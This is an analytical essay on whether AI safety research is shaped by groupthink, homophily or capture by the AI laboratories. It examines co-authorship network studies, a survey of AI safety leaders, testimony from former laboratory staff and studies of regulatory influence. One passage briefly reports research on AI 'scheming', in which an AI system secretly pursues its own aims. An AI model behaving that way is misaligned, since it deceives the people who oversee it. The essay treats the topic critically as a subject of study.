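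The evaluation also applied the term "intellectual capture" to IMF staff's deference to governments. Staff felt uncomfortable challenging the authorities of rich countries on regulation, and were sometimes in awe of their reputation and expertise. This is Kwak's status mechanism, and the finding in the evaluation closest to cultural capture. The main text calls it "perhaps a case of intellectual capture", but the foreword by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office lists intellectual capture among the causes without the "perhaps". Some deference was reasonable, because the authorities had more data on their banks and many more economists than the IMF.

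Two comparisons in Lamdany and colleagues help to separate deference from shared beliefs. In the first, the same IMF unit covered Ireland and the United Kingdom, which had similar weaknesses. It warned about the Irish financial system's exposure to an overheated property market, but in the United Kingdom it considered mainly how a fall in property prices would affect consumer spending. Deference to a powerful member can explain that difference, which is hard to explain by a shared faith in markets. In the second, Iceland's banking sector had grown from about the size of the national economy in 2003 to almost ten times that size, and in 2007 the IMF still called the country's prospects "enviable". The staff had little reason to fear Iceland or be in awe of it, so their mistake probably came from wrong beliefs about banks rather than from deference.

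The confidential discussions suggest that much of the optimism was sincere. In July 2007 staff were still telling the Board that global growth would remain strong. But staff worried about their careers would be careful in Board meetings too. The Fed is a useful comparison because it recorded its policymakers' own meetings. Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, in *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found surprisingly little recognition in the transcripts that a serious collapse was coming. Golub, Kaya and Reay found that Fed officials knew about the relevant market developments but seldom paid attention to them. Neither result suggests that officials foresaw the crisis and hid it.

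In their published response, the IMF's staff disputed the diagnosis, calling groupthink "as much a description as an explanation" (IMF, 2011). They argued that they had considered contrary views and misjudged them, that regulators had withheld important data, and that most financial experts from many countries and backgrounds had also missed the crisis. They added that the people whom the evaluators credited with foresight were macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, not a diverse group.

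Staff had an obvious interest in this defence, but their point about other experts is good. If people outside the IMF made the same mistake, something inside it can't be the whole explanation. The point about doctorates is weaker, because if nearly all prominent macroeconomists trained in those two countries, so did most of those who were right and most of those who were wrong. The complaint about data also has an answer, since the evaluators noted that staff had ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth, borrowing and household finances, and that missing data had not stopped them from praising the financial system.

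Overall, the findings best fit a shared set of beliefs, reinforced by deference to powerful governments and some fear of contradicting them. The consensus also did badly on Miller's conditions, because staff neglected evidence that seemed to contradict it and most of them came from one branch of economics. The IMF relied largely on American, British and European authorities for assessments of the financial sector, so its agreement with them was much like that of Goldman's disciples and gave other countries little extra reason for confidence.

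### Combined charges

As the IMF case suggests, more than one charge can be true at once, and one problem can lead to another. In medicine, for example, most doctors believed for about 30 years from the mid-1950s that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, although a minority blamed bacteria. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to make his case. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

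Miller attributes the mistaken consensus about ulcers to several unrelated influences. An eminent scientist had seemed to refute the bacterial theory in 1954, and its supporters had less status. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies also earned more from antacids that patients took continually than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. Tucker, in *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003), treats shared knowledge as one possible explanation of agreement, to be compared with others. He thinks many different biases are unlikely to all favor the same conclusion in a large and varied group, but the ulcer case suggests that they can.

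But the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that the bacterial theory did not fit the rest of the evidence well enough until the mid-1980s. If he is right, the doctors' consensus was reasonable but wrong, and the companies' interest may have made little difference to it. A critic therefore has to show that the consensus would have been weaker without the influences they list, not just that those influences could have contributed.

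A combined charge is also less probable than its parts. If there is a 40% chance that a laboratory has threatened Ruth's employer and a 30% chance that her team suppresses doubt, the chance of both can't exceed 30%, and it is 12% if the two are unrelated. Each cause added to a story is another claim that could be false, even though it may make the story sound more convincing by explaining more of the details.

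The worst combinations of these criticisms can explain any observation. A critic might say that evaluators who agree with the laboratories show capture, and that those who disagree are token opponents who make the capture look respectable. Then no evaluator's opinion could count against the charge. But agreement and disagreement can't both be evidence of capture. If capture makes agreement more likely than rival explanations do, it must make disagreement less likely, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

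Suppose, using invented numbers, that the critic thinks the charge has a 50% chance of being true. She expects an 80% chance of finding agreement if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false. If she finds agreement, she should raise her estimate to 57%. If she finds disagreement, she should lower it to 33%. If she would raise her estimate in both cases, she should have started higher, and she learns nothing from the observation.

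Token dissent exists, as Johnson's treatment of Bill Moyers showed. A critic can allow for it by saying in advance what would count as real dissent. She might count disagreement as real if it changed a published conclusion or delayed a model's release, and then check how often that happened.

A combined charge can be tested the same way if each part has a definite role. Suppose a critic claims that Ruth's team is lenient because most members came from the laboratory and share its outlook, while the rest keep quiet for fear of losing access to its models. If the critic is right, recruits from elsewhere should have more private doubts than the former laboratory staff, and they should speak up if a law guarantees access. If the former laboratory staff have just as many private doubts, or if guaranteed access changes nothing, at least part of the charge is wrong.

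## Is the AI safety network merely clustered, or does it silence doubt?

Ties between AI safety researchers are easier to observe than their doubts, because joint papers list their authors. Two recent studies of co-authorship seem to contradict each other. One found a deep split between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased hiring software and intrusive surveillance. The other found that chains of co-authors connect nearly everyone in the field.

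### A split between safety and ethics

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller made the larger count in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from the 2020–2025 proceedings of twelve AI conferences and searched them for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Many of the matching papers were irrelevant, so they had a language model judge whether each one was mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

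They labelled a paper "safety" if it contained only safety keywords, "ethics" if it contained only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it contained both. They labelled authors the same way, based on all their papers, and kept the 4,564 who had at least two papers. Of the ties between these authors, 83.1% joined people in the same group. Of the ties involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%.

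It may look like a mistake that the overall figure is higher than both of the others. But a tie between a safety author and an ethics author counts once in the overall total, while it lowers the figure for each group. A calculation that Roytburg and Miller don't give shows that the three percentages fit together if there are only two groups:

- For every 100 ties between the groups, there are 277 within safety (73.5 / 26.5 = 2.77) and 214 within ethics (68.2 / 31.8 = 2.14).
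- So 491 of every 591 ties are within a group, which is 83.1%.

The same method reproduces all ten overall figures in the study's results table to within a tenth of a percentage point. It also gives safety authors about 55% of the tie-ends and ethics authors 45%, so about 51% of ties would fall within a group if mixing were random. Assortativity is therefore (0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or about 0.66, compared with 0.54 for sensor researchers sorted by institution.

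But Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of these authors as mixed, and a count with two groups has no place for them. They must either have left the mixed authors out or assigned each one to a side, and neither the paper nor its appendix explains which. Their labelling rule settles the question. A pure safety author has no paper with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has no paper with a safety keyword, so the two can't have written a paper together. If Roytburg and Miller had left out the mixed authors, every remaining tie would have been within a group and the result would have been 100%. So they probably put each mixed author on whichever side had more of that person's keywords. (The published version links to their code, so somebody could check.)

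Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as the share of collaborations between authors who work only on safety or only on ethics, but about half of the people counted have used the vocabulary of both. Only 9% of authors with a single paper have used both. Some of the difference arises because authors with more papers have more chances to use both sets of keywords, but it also suggests that people who stay in these subjects often work on both.

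The labels also make the groups look more closed than they are. A joint paper full of safety keywords moves both authors' scores towards safety, so writing together makes them look more alike, and that likeness is then counted as evidence that researchers work with people like themselves. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't correct for the problem.

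Their second network mostly avoids the problem, because it connects papers that share an author, and each paper's label comes from its own text. In that network, 71.2% of ties join papers of the same kind, compared with about 52% expected by chance, so assortativity is only about 0.40. Authors tend to stay with one subject, but more than half of the ties involving a safety paper connect it to an ethics paper, so it is hard to call the divide a schism.

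### Do a few people hold the two sides together?

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between safety and ethics depends on very few people. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers carry over 85% of the connections. In their results, however, the 5% are the authors with the most co-authors, and over 85% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors pass through them.

| Authors with the most ties | Actual network | Same network, labels shuffled | Ties rewired at random |
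|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Shuffling the safety and ethics labels removes any real division between the two groups, yet the top 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the paths. The concentration therefore almost entirely reflects how prolific some authors are, and would appear even if the labels meant nothing. So would the network's apparent fragility. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero in both the real network and the two random versions.

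The figures on distance are better evidence of a gap. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are that close, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author, probably because ethics researchers have fewer co-authors.

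The study also covers a different population from the one critics of AI safety usually mean. Its safety keywords include "explainability", "testing" and "validation", which many machine-learning researchers use without belonging to any safety community. It excludes preprints and company reports, where much of the AI safety network publishes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they gathered 1,397 of their 1,780 safety papers from 35 organisations and individual researchers. Ruth's reports would probably appear in neither collection.

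### A field that crosses sectors

Two doctoral students in social science made the second count in 2026. They chose 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, starting with landmark papers and checking their choices against expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and over 95% of them belong to one connected cluster. That share is about the same as in biomedical research and far above the 19% in research on human-AI teaming.

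The students report an assortativity of only 0.087 for the network of institutions. They don't name the attribute they used, but they give the score while discussing ties within and between types of institution, so the attribute is probably sector (university, company or nonprofit). If so, institutions work with other sectors almost as often as chance would predict. But "assortativity" can also mean the tendency of well-connected members of a network to connect to each other. If the students computed that, the score doesn't measure how much sectors mix.

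The laboratories seem to be an exception to this mixing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were more central in the network. The students took this as a sign that the laboratories work mostly among themselves. People with several affiliations connect the sectors, and most of them had moved between academia and industry in mid-career. They make up less than 10% of all authors, but over 60% of the quarter who most often lie on the shortest paths between other authors. This is partly automatic, because someone usually needs at least two papers to show two affiliations, and people with more papers tend to be more central.

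Commenters objected that hand-picking the collection of papers shapes the result. One said that the training programme MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that adding those listed by similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. The same commenter thought universities might look central only because fellows on these programmes have mentors from other institutions. Another noted that about 5,000 papers cited a single paper in the collection, which would give a much larger population to sample. The students answered that keywords might distort the picture of such a fragmented field, and that they planned to test a larger collection.

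The objection applies especially to the 95% figure. The students found many of the papers by following prominent researchers, and papers found that way are likely to share authors. A sample that included obscure papers by newcomers would probably contain more disconnected groups.

### Sorted by subject, joined across sectors

The two counts can both be right because one groups people by subject and the other by sector. Suppose Ruth, a safety researcher, has written papers with ten people. Nine work on safety and one on ethics, but four are at universities, three at laboratories and three at nonprofits. Her co-authors mostly share her subject but are spread across sectors. If most safety researchers are like her, a new method of testing models will pass easily from a laboratory to an evaluator, but an objection from AI ethics will reach few of them through a co-author.

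But sorting by subject doesn't explain the dispute between safety and ethics very well. In Golub and Jackson's model, even an assortativity of 0.66 would leave only about 12% of a disagreement after five rounds of discussion. Safety and ethics researchers have been arguing for years, which suggests that they disagree for reasons other than lack of contact. Roytburg and Miller describe two such reasons. Critics from ethics argue that focusing on a speculative catastrophe diverts money and talent from people whom AI is already harming, while critics from safety argue that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

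The two sides still share some concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 papers and found that ethics research dealt more with injustice and present harms, and safety research more with risks from what AI systems may become able to do, but researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say the two sides can try to discredit each other, refuse to engage, share conferences while talking past each other, or look for common problems while admitting their differences, and they recommend the last. Counting how often safety researchers do each would show how they treat outside critics, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers, not how researchers behave.

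Neither co-authorship study measures sorting by former employer, city or social circle, the ties that critics of Ruth's world complain about. Celia Ford's reporting in Transformer suggests why such sorting happens. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told her that when he was choosing people for a new team, it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. Choosing people for this practical reason would produce homophily even if nobody cared what an applicant believed.

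### Which bodies could have groupthink?

Janis's theory covers only small, cohesive groups that make decisions, so groupthink in AI safety is most likely in a body such as a laboratory's release committee. Its members may have worked together for years, and they may face a deadline and all know what the chief executive prefers. A board of directors could also qualify, though one that meets four times a year may not be very cohesive.

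A grant panel is a less dramatic case because its decisions are seldom urgent. But if a panel of six people funds many of the groups in a field, the whole field can end up sharing the panel's blind spot, even when each group decides carefully. An outsider might then mistake the result for groupthink among hundreds of people, when only the six panel members had suppressed their doubts.

The field as a whole can't have groupthink in this sense, because it makes no joint decisions. Its members can still share assumptions, copy one another and misjudge what their colleagues think, but those are separate problems with their own evidence.

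Critics often use "groupthink" in a looser sense. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. The paper compares claims about scheming with 1970s research that exaggerated apes' ability to learn language. It warns of "groupthink" because most of the papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The danger it describes is that people who share an expectation will read too much into ambiguous results. This is a serious criticism, but it concerns confirmation bias in a group formed by homophily. A researcher could test it by giving the same transcripts to people who don't share the expectation.

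Evidence of groupthink in Janis's sense would have to come from inside a particular body. For a release committee, it might be private messages in which members expressed doubts before a meeting, and minutes showing that they all approved the release. It should also cover decisions that went well, to avoid studying only fiascos. The public evidence about AI safety concerns researchers' papers, opinions and working conditions, and doesn't include such records.

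### Evidence that people keep quiet

The most specific testimony comes from former OpenAI staff who spoke to Transformer. One, who asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched research papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than scientific merit. This scrutiny also affected which projects people started, he said, since nobody wants to spend months on work the company may not let them publish. A former OpenAI researcher said there was a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

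If these accounts are right, some findings about risk never reach the public. But this is not groupthink, because the researchers kept quiet expecting their employer to block them, and they may have discussed their doubts freely with colleagues. The pressure also consistently pushes in one direction, which fits the charges about industry influence better. The testimony comes from very few people at one company, so it doesn't show how common the problem is at evaluators or nonprofits.

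Studies of the field's culture describe how a shared outlook could spread without any such pressure. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how the field formed its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these practices turned several overlapping communities, including effective altruism, into a single "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

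Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of her future work. She joins a reading group, finds the community's forums, chooses a career to reduce risks from AI and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. By then the community has shaped most of her professional decisions, although nobody has told her to hide anything. Influence has long been hard to separate from choice, and her story could equally describe someone who worried about AI from the start and looked for others who agreed.

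The study is now two years old, and the field has since grown and moved further into government and industry. But *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) still uses the study as a starting point, and says the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes a code of conduct under which researchers would publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders could challenge them. This would help with errors in published work, but it wouldn't reveal doubts that people chose not to write down.

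The forums provide evidence in both directions. According to Ford, working on AI alignment professionally isn't enough to join the AI Alignment Forum. A newcomer must earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, its more open parent site. Members could use this requirement to exclude people who disagree with them. But Ford also found that both forums host detailed, good-faith arguments of a kind rare in academic journals.

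Superiors can also encourage a view instead of suppressing its opposite. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interviewer spoke to 25 experts about whether AI systems might soon improve themselves by doing AI research. Researchers at the leading laboratories discussed the idea regularly with colleagues, with encouragement from those above them, while academics were consistently sceptical. The laboratory staff may know more, since they see the newest systems first, or they may be absorbing their employers' outlook. Interviews at one point in time can't distinguish these explanations. (MATS funded the study.)

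### How widely do people disagree?

If the field silenced doubt effectively, its members should give similar answers to important questions. The best recent test is *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which reports answers from 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers collected the answers in February of that year and defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

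| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI is as likely as not | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

Respondents' estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely. The middle half run from about 14% to 50%, and nine people put the chance at 70% or more. Some of the spread comes from the wording, because respondents disagreed about what would count as disempowerment.

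They also disagreed about what to do. People who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more resources for preventing a takeover by AI systems that humans can't control, while those who expected it later tended to want fewer. They agreed more about the danger that a person or government could use AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Each could name up to three areas most in need of significantly more resources, and only 15% named technical safety research. It came tenth of 14, and a group protecting its own speciality would probably have ranked it higher.

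One survey respondent wanted a separate category for a slowdown or moratorium on AI development and would have given it "much more". The survey's list of priorities had no such category, so it is unknown how many others agreed. Another respondent complained that most AI safety fellowships serve as "internship programmes for the labs" and thought the field should do more than that. People also express different views in public about working with the laboratories. The essay against evaluation regimes is one example, and one commenter on the survey described people close to Anthropic as more positive about racing to build advanced AI than the group behind the summit was.

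Some people in the field also disagree about research agendas. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings, has been among the field's most fashionable subjects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called it "misguided" and attributed its popularity to Anthropic's leadership and the funders associated with it. Ford reported in Transformer that Google DeepMind was in effect withdrawing from some of its work on the subject. The field evidently allows open criticism of a popular agenda, at least from someone who runs his own organisation. A first-year fellow who hopes for a grant from one of those funders may feel less free to criticise it.

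### Anonymous and signed opinions

Comparing what people say anonymously with what they say under their usual names would give more direct evidence of self-censorship. A rough comparison is possible because the survey published its respondents' comments without names, and people argued about it in the comments below from their usual forum accounts.

The signed comments were at least as blunt as the anonymous ones. One commenter accused the organisers of an "echo chambre" effect. The commenter said they had invited people partly for their views, asked them to read memos by central figures, then polled them and presented the results as the agreement of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that those invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about such risks. An organiser accepted that the group was selected but doubted that the memos had influenced people much, because participants'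 votes had decided which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered before reading them.

People also don't seem to need anonymity to sound alarmed. A researcher posting as Buck put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, which is higher than the survey's median for any such catastrophe this century. But in this community, a high estimate may be easier to state publicly than a low one. Self-censorship is more likely to affect someone who thinks the danger is tiny, or who wants to criticise a funder by name.

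The comparison has other weaknesses. The signed comments leave out anyone who stayed silent, and the survey covers only the 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers published, at least anonymously. If people with unwelcome views were more likely to refuse, those 59 would look more united than the summit's attendees were.

### Wide on tactics, narrow on premises

A critic could reply that all this disagreement is about tactics. On this view, safety researchers argue about dates, methods and funding but take for granted that AI may soon become powerful enough to threaten humanity, and people who reject that premise are missing from the argument.

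The summit survey partly supports this reply. No respondent put the chance of catastrophe below 5%, and none gave a date later than 2045 for a 50% chance of AGI. One commenter compared these dates with a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Only about a quarter of those researchers gave a date before 2045 for the full automation of tasks or occupations, and half gave dates between about 2045 and some time after 2120.

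The two surveys aren't equivalent, because full automation is a harder standard than 90% of jobs, and AI systems improved a great deal in the years between them, so some of the researchers would probably give earlier dates now. But the commenter thought the results differed mainly because the surveys covered different people, and selection must explain some of the difference. Another commenter observed that somebody who thinks AGI is very far away has little reason to become an AI safety leader. A person who worries about present harms is more likely to work in AI ethics, and unlikely to attend a summit on humanity's survival.

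This narrowness is value homophily, and it can arise without anyone silencing anyone. Most specialist fields have something like it. Few people at a cardiology conference doubt that heart disease deserves attention. That agreement does no harm when a government asks them how to treat heart attacks, but it becomes a problem if the government asks them how much of the health budget should go to heart disease. AI safety researchers are likewise good people to ask how to test a model for deception. But their agreement that the danger is large is much weaker evidence about its size, because that belief helped bring them into the field, though their arguments for it may still be good.

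The definition of the field also affects how narrow it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems as AI safety. They note that researchers and organisations in the field often talk in ways that conflict with it. Under the simple definition, most of Roytburg and Miller's ethics authors are safety researchers, and the field contains a large and vocal opposition to its best-known premise. Under a definition that requires concern about catastrophe, the same people are outsiders. A critic who uses the narrow definition should expect the members to agree on that concern, because the definition selects for it.

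The charge of narrow premises is therefore stronger when it concerns who gets heard. One commenter on the survey proposed asking whether an event invites the sharpest critics from each school of thought, and guessed that the summit would score "not great, not terrible". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 why safety researchers outside universities didn't publish in the usual academic venues. One reason, according to Transformer, was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Researchers who believe that will seldom meet critics, so they have no need to suppress them.

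### What researchers have yet to measure

The available studies support a charge of homophily by subject and outlook, although the split with AI ethics is smaller than the published figures suggest. The studies don't show how many people in the AI safety network have withheld doubts, how often, or whether they did so more than people in comparable fields. The comparison with other fields matters because some self-censorship is probably normal in any group, as Robert Baron argued.

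*Big Picture AI Safety* suggests part of a better method. The interviewer asked people to answer from their own understanding as far as possible, rather than defer to others, and asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made. A researcher could also ask each person what they think about a question, what they would say about it in public, and what they expect most colleagues think about it. A large gap between the first two answers would indicate that people were holding back. If most people also overestimated how much their colleagues agreed with the standard view, that would be pluralistic ignorance.

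People might still be cautious with an interviewer, so researchers could instead survey 400 people, asking whether evaluators' published reports understate the risks they find. Half, chosen at random, would answer anonymously, and the other half would agree to let the researchers publish their names. If 35% of the anonymous group said yes but only 20% of the named group did, the best estimate would be that 15% of people hold that view but won't express it under their own names, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. With only 59 people, the margin would be about 22 points, too wide to detect a gap of that size. The researchers would also have to ask what people feared would happen if they spoke, because fear of angering a laboratory calls for a different remedy than fear of disappointing a friend.

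## Have the AI laboratories captured AI safety, and by what route?

A researcher who fears that angering a laboratory could hurt her is probably right, because laboratories hire many of the field's people, pay for some of its work and decide who may test their models. Some critics accuse the laboratories of using this influence to keep oversight weak, while others accuse laboratories and safety groups of jointly seeking strict rules that would shut out smaller rivals.

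### Too much regulation, or too little?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on 14 October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for what he described as a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

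He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge and stressed what he had in common with Vice-President JD Vance. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company.

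Sacks's charge doesn't fit California's SB 53 well, although Anthropic had endorsed the bill the month before. The law makes developers of the most powerful models publish their safety plans, but its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that wanted to keep start-ups out would have little reason to back a law that spares them most of its requirements. Sacks could answer that state laws add up and that every start-up hopes to become large. He would still have to show that the law served the public badly and that Anthropic was the reason for it.

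Accusations of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, question the sincerity of some companies and investors who make such accusations. Venture capitalists such as Sacks invest in start-ups, which gain from lighter rules. That is a reason to ask him for evidence, but not to assume he is wrong.

A former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described a more believable version of the charge. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. This would hurt a rival laboratory that spends less on safety, rather than a start-up. But if the existing practice is good, the public gains when the rival adopts it, and the change isn't capture.

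The opposite accusation is that an industry gets the rules weakened, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about this, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. In early 2024, one of the three thought that AI companies had no reason to build regulatory barriers yet because they had not found a way to make money from their products, but they have since found one.

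A company may oppose a duty that would bind it and support one that would bind a rival, sometimes in the same bill. A critic therefore has to look at what a laboratory asked for, not just whether it is "for regulation".

### Who is there to capture?

Capture in the strict sense requires a regulatory policy that the industry can shift. AI safety research isn't a regulatory policy, so nobody can capture the field in that sense, however much they fund it. The laboratories could capture a legislature that writes AI laws or an agency that enforces them. Government institutes are a less clear case, because UK AISI and its American counterpart can't forbid a company to release a model, but they advise governments that can make laws. A laboratory that got the institutes to soften their findings might weaken policy indirectly.

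Private evaluators such as Ruth's employer could be captured once a law gives them duties. Under SB 315 in Illinois, audits are due from 2028, and California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. When a statute requires an audit, the auditor helps decide what the statute means in practice, and a lenient auditor can weaken it as much as a lenient inspector could. A critic should look at who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether the company can replace one who is too strict.

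Some people prefer private overseers because they expect industry to capture a government one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would be vulnerable to capture by AI companies and by groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and the media. The danger from threatened groups is real, and critics of the laboratories seldom mention it. But private overseers who compete for a company's business have a reason to promise it lenient oversight. The US Office of Thrift Supervision seems to have done that before 2008, even though it was a government agency.

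All of these bodies are vulnerable to capture because they need information from others. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, which in AI mostly means the dominant companies. A legislator can get a second opinion on a tax more easily than on an unreleased model, which hardly anyone outside the laboratory can assess.

### What two studies of industry influence counted

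Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) | An example from the interviews |
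|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling lawmakers that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research that needs the companies' computers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
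| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

The seven who named status described only one of Kwak's three mechanisms. Nobody suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought some had with banking. One interviewee did think AI auditors were open to influence, because they speak at the same events as the companies.

Although the experts saw influence nearly everywhere, most did not think it had yet captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also caution against concluding that it has. They could not easily have tested for capture, because that means showing that policy has moved away from an agreed goal, and their interviewees suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to staying competitive.

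Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, reached a much more alarming conclusion from newspapers. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news stories about AI regulation. They combined their notes with earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil, and drew up a list of mechanisms that they revised as they used it. The final version has 27 mechanisms in five groups:

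- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings
- conflicting involvement, such as the revolving door
- market influence, such as a dominant company setting standards for everyone
- evasion of the law, such as ignoring it or retaliating against whistleblowers
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down risks

They then applied the list to 100 articles. The first 25 came from a collection the experts had compiled. To find the rest, the researchers searched for coverage around three international AI summits, which produced 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters stories, narrowed these to 181 by title, and sampled 75 of them. Two people read each article and marked the mechanisms they saw. They found 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters stories.

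The readers often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They resolved their differences by discussion and dropped any label they couldn't agree on, so the final list is more careful than the first. But another pair of readers might well have arrived at different numbers.

The results also depended heavily on the source of the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The experts had deliberately collected stories about capture, so the Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news coverage, though most lobbying never gets into the news.

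Neither study measured whether anyone changed a policy. Suppose a company's lobbyists meet a minister about a clause they dislike. An expert who mentioned the lobbying would add one to Wei and colleagues' count, and a newspaper report of the meeting would add one to Birhane and colleagues', whether or not the government dropped the clause. Some of the 27 mechanisms don't involve a regulator. For example, a company that breaks copyright law may benefit from weak enforcement without having caused it.

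Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results provide no evidence about causal effects on regulation. They still call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which would make sense only if the effects were large. Their list is useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for.

A study could measure influence by comparing drafts of a law. Researchers would collect every amendment that companies and other groups requested and check which ones the legislators adopted. This would show which groups got what they asked for, but not whether the changes were bad for the public.

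### Money, access and jobs

Most evaluators are nonprofits, and donors pay for much of their work. In 2024, METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors. METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them.

Some of the field's donors own part of a laboratory. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many safety organisations, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also invested. A donor with shares in Anthropic has a financial reason to want it to do well. But he may have bought the shares because he already thought it was the most responsible laboratory, in which case the same views explain both his grants and his investment.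 To show that the shares influenced his grants, a critic would need to find work that he refused to fund, or stopped funding, because it threatened Anthropic.

Direct payments are becoming more important. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up the evaluation of advanced AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year each. Celia Ford counted $205 million in Coefficient Giving's grants over almost two years, so Anthropic alone expects to spend at nearly twice that rate. If it does, an AI laboratory could become one of the largest funders of work to check AI laboratories.

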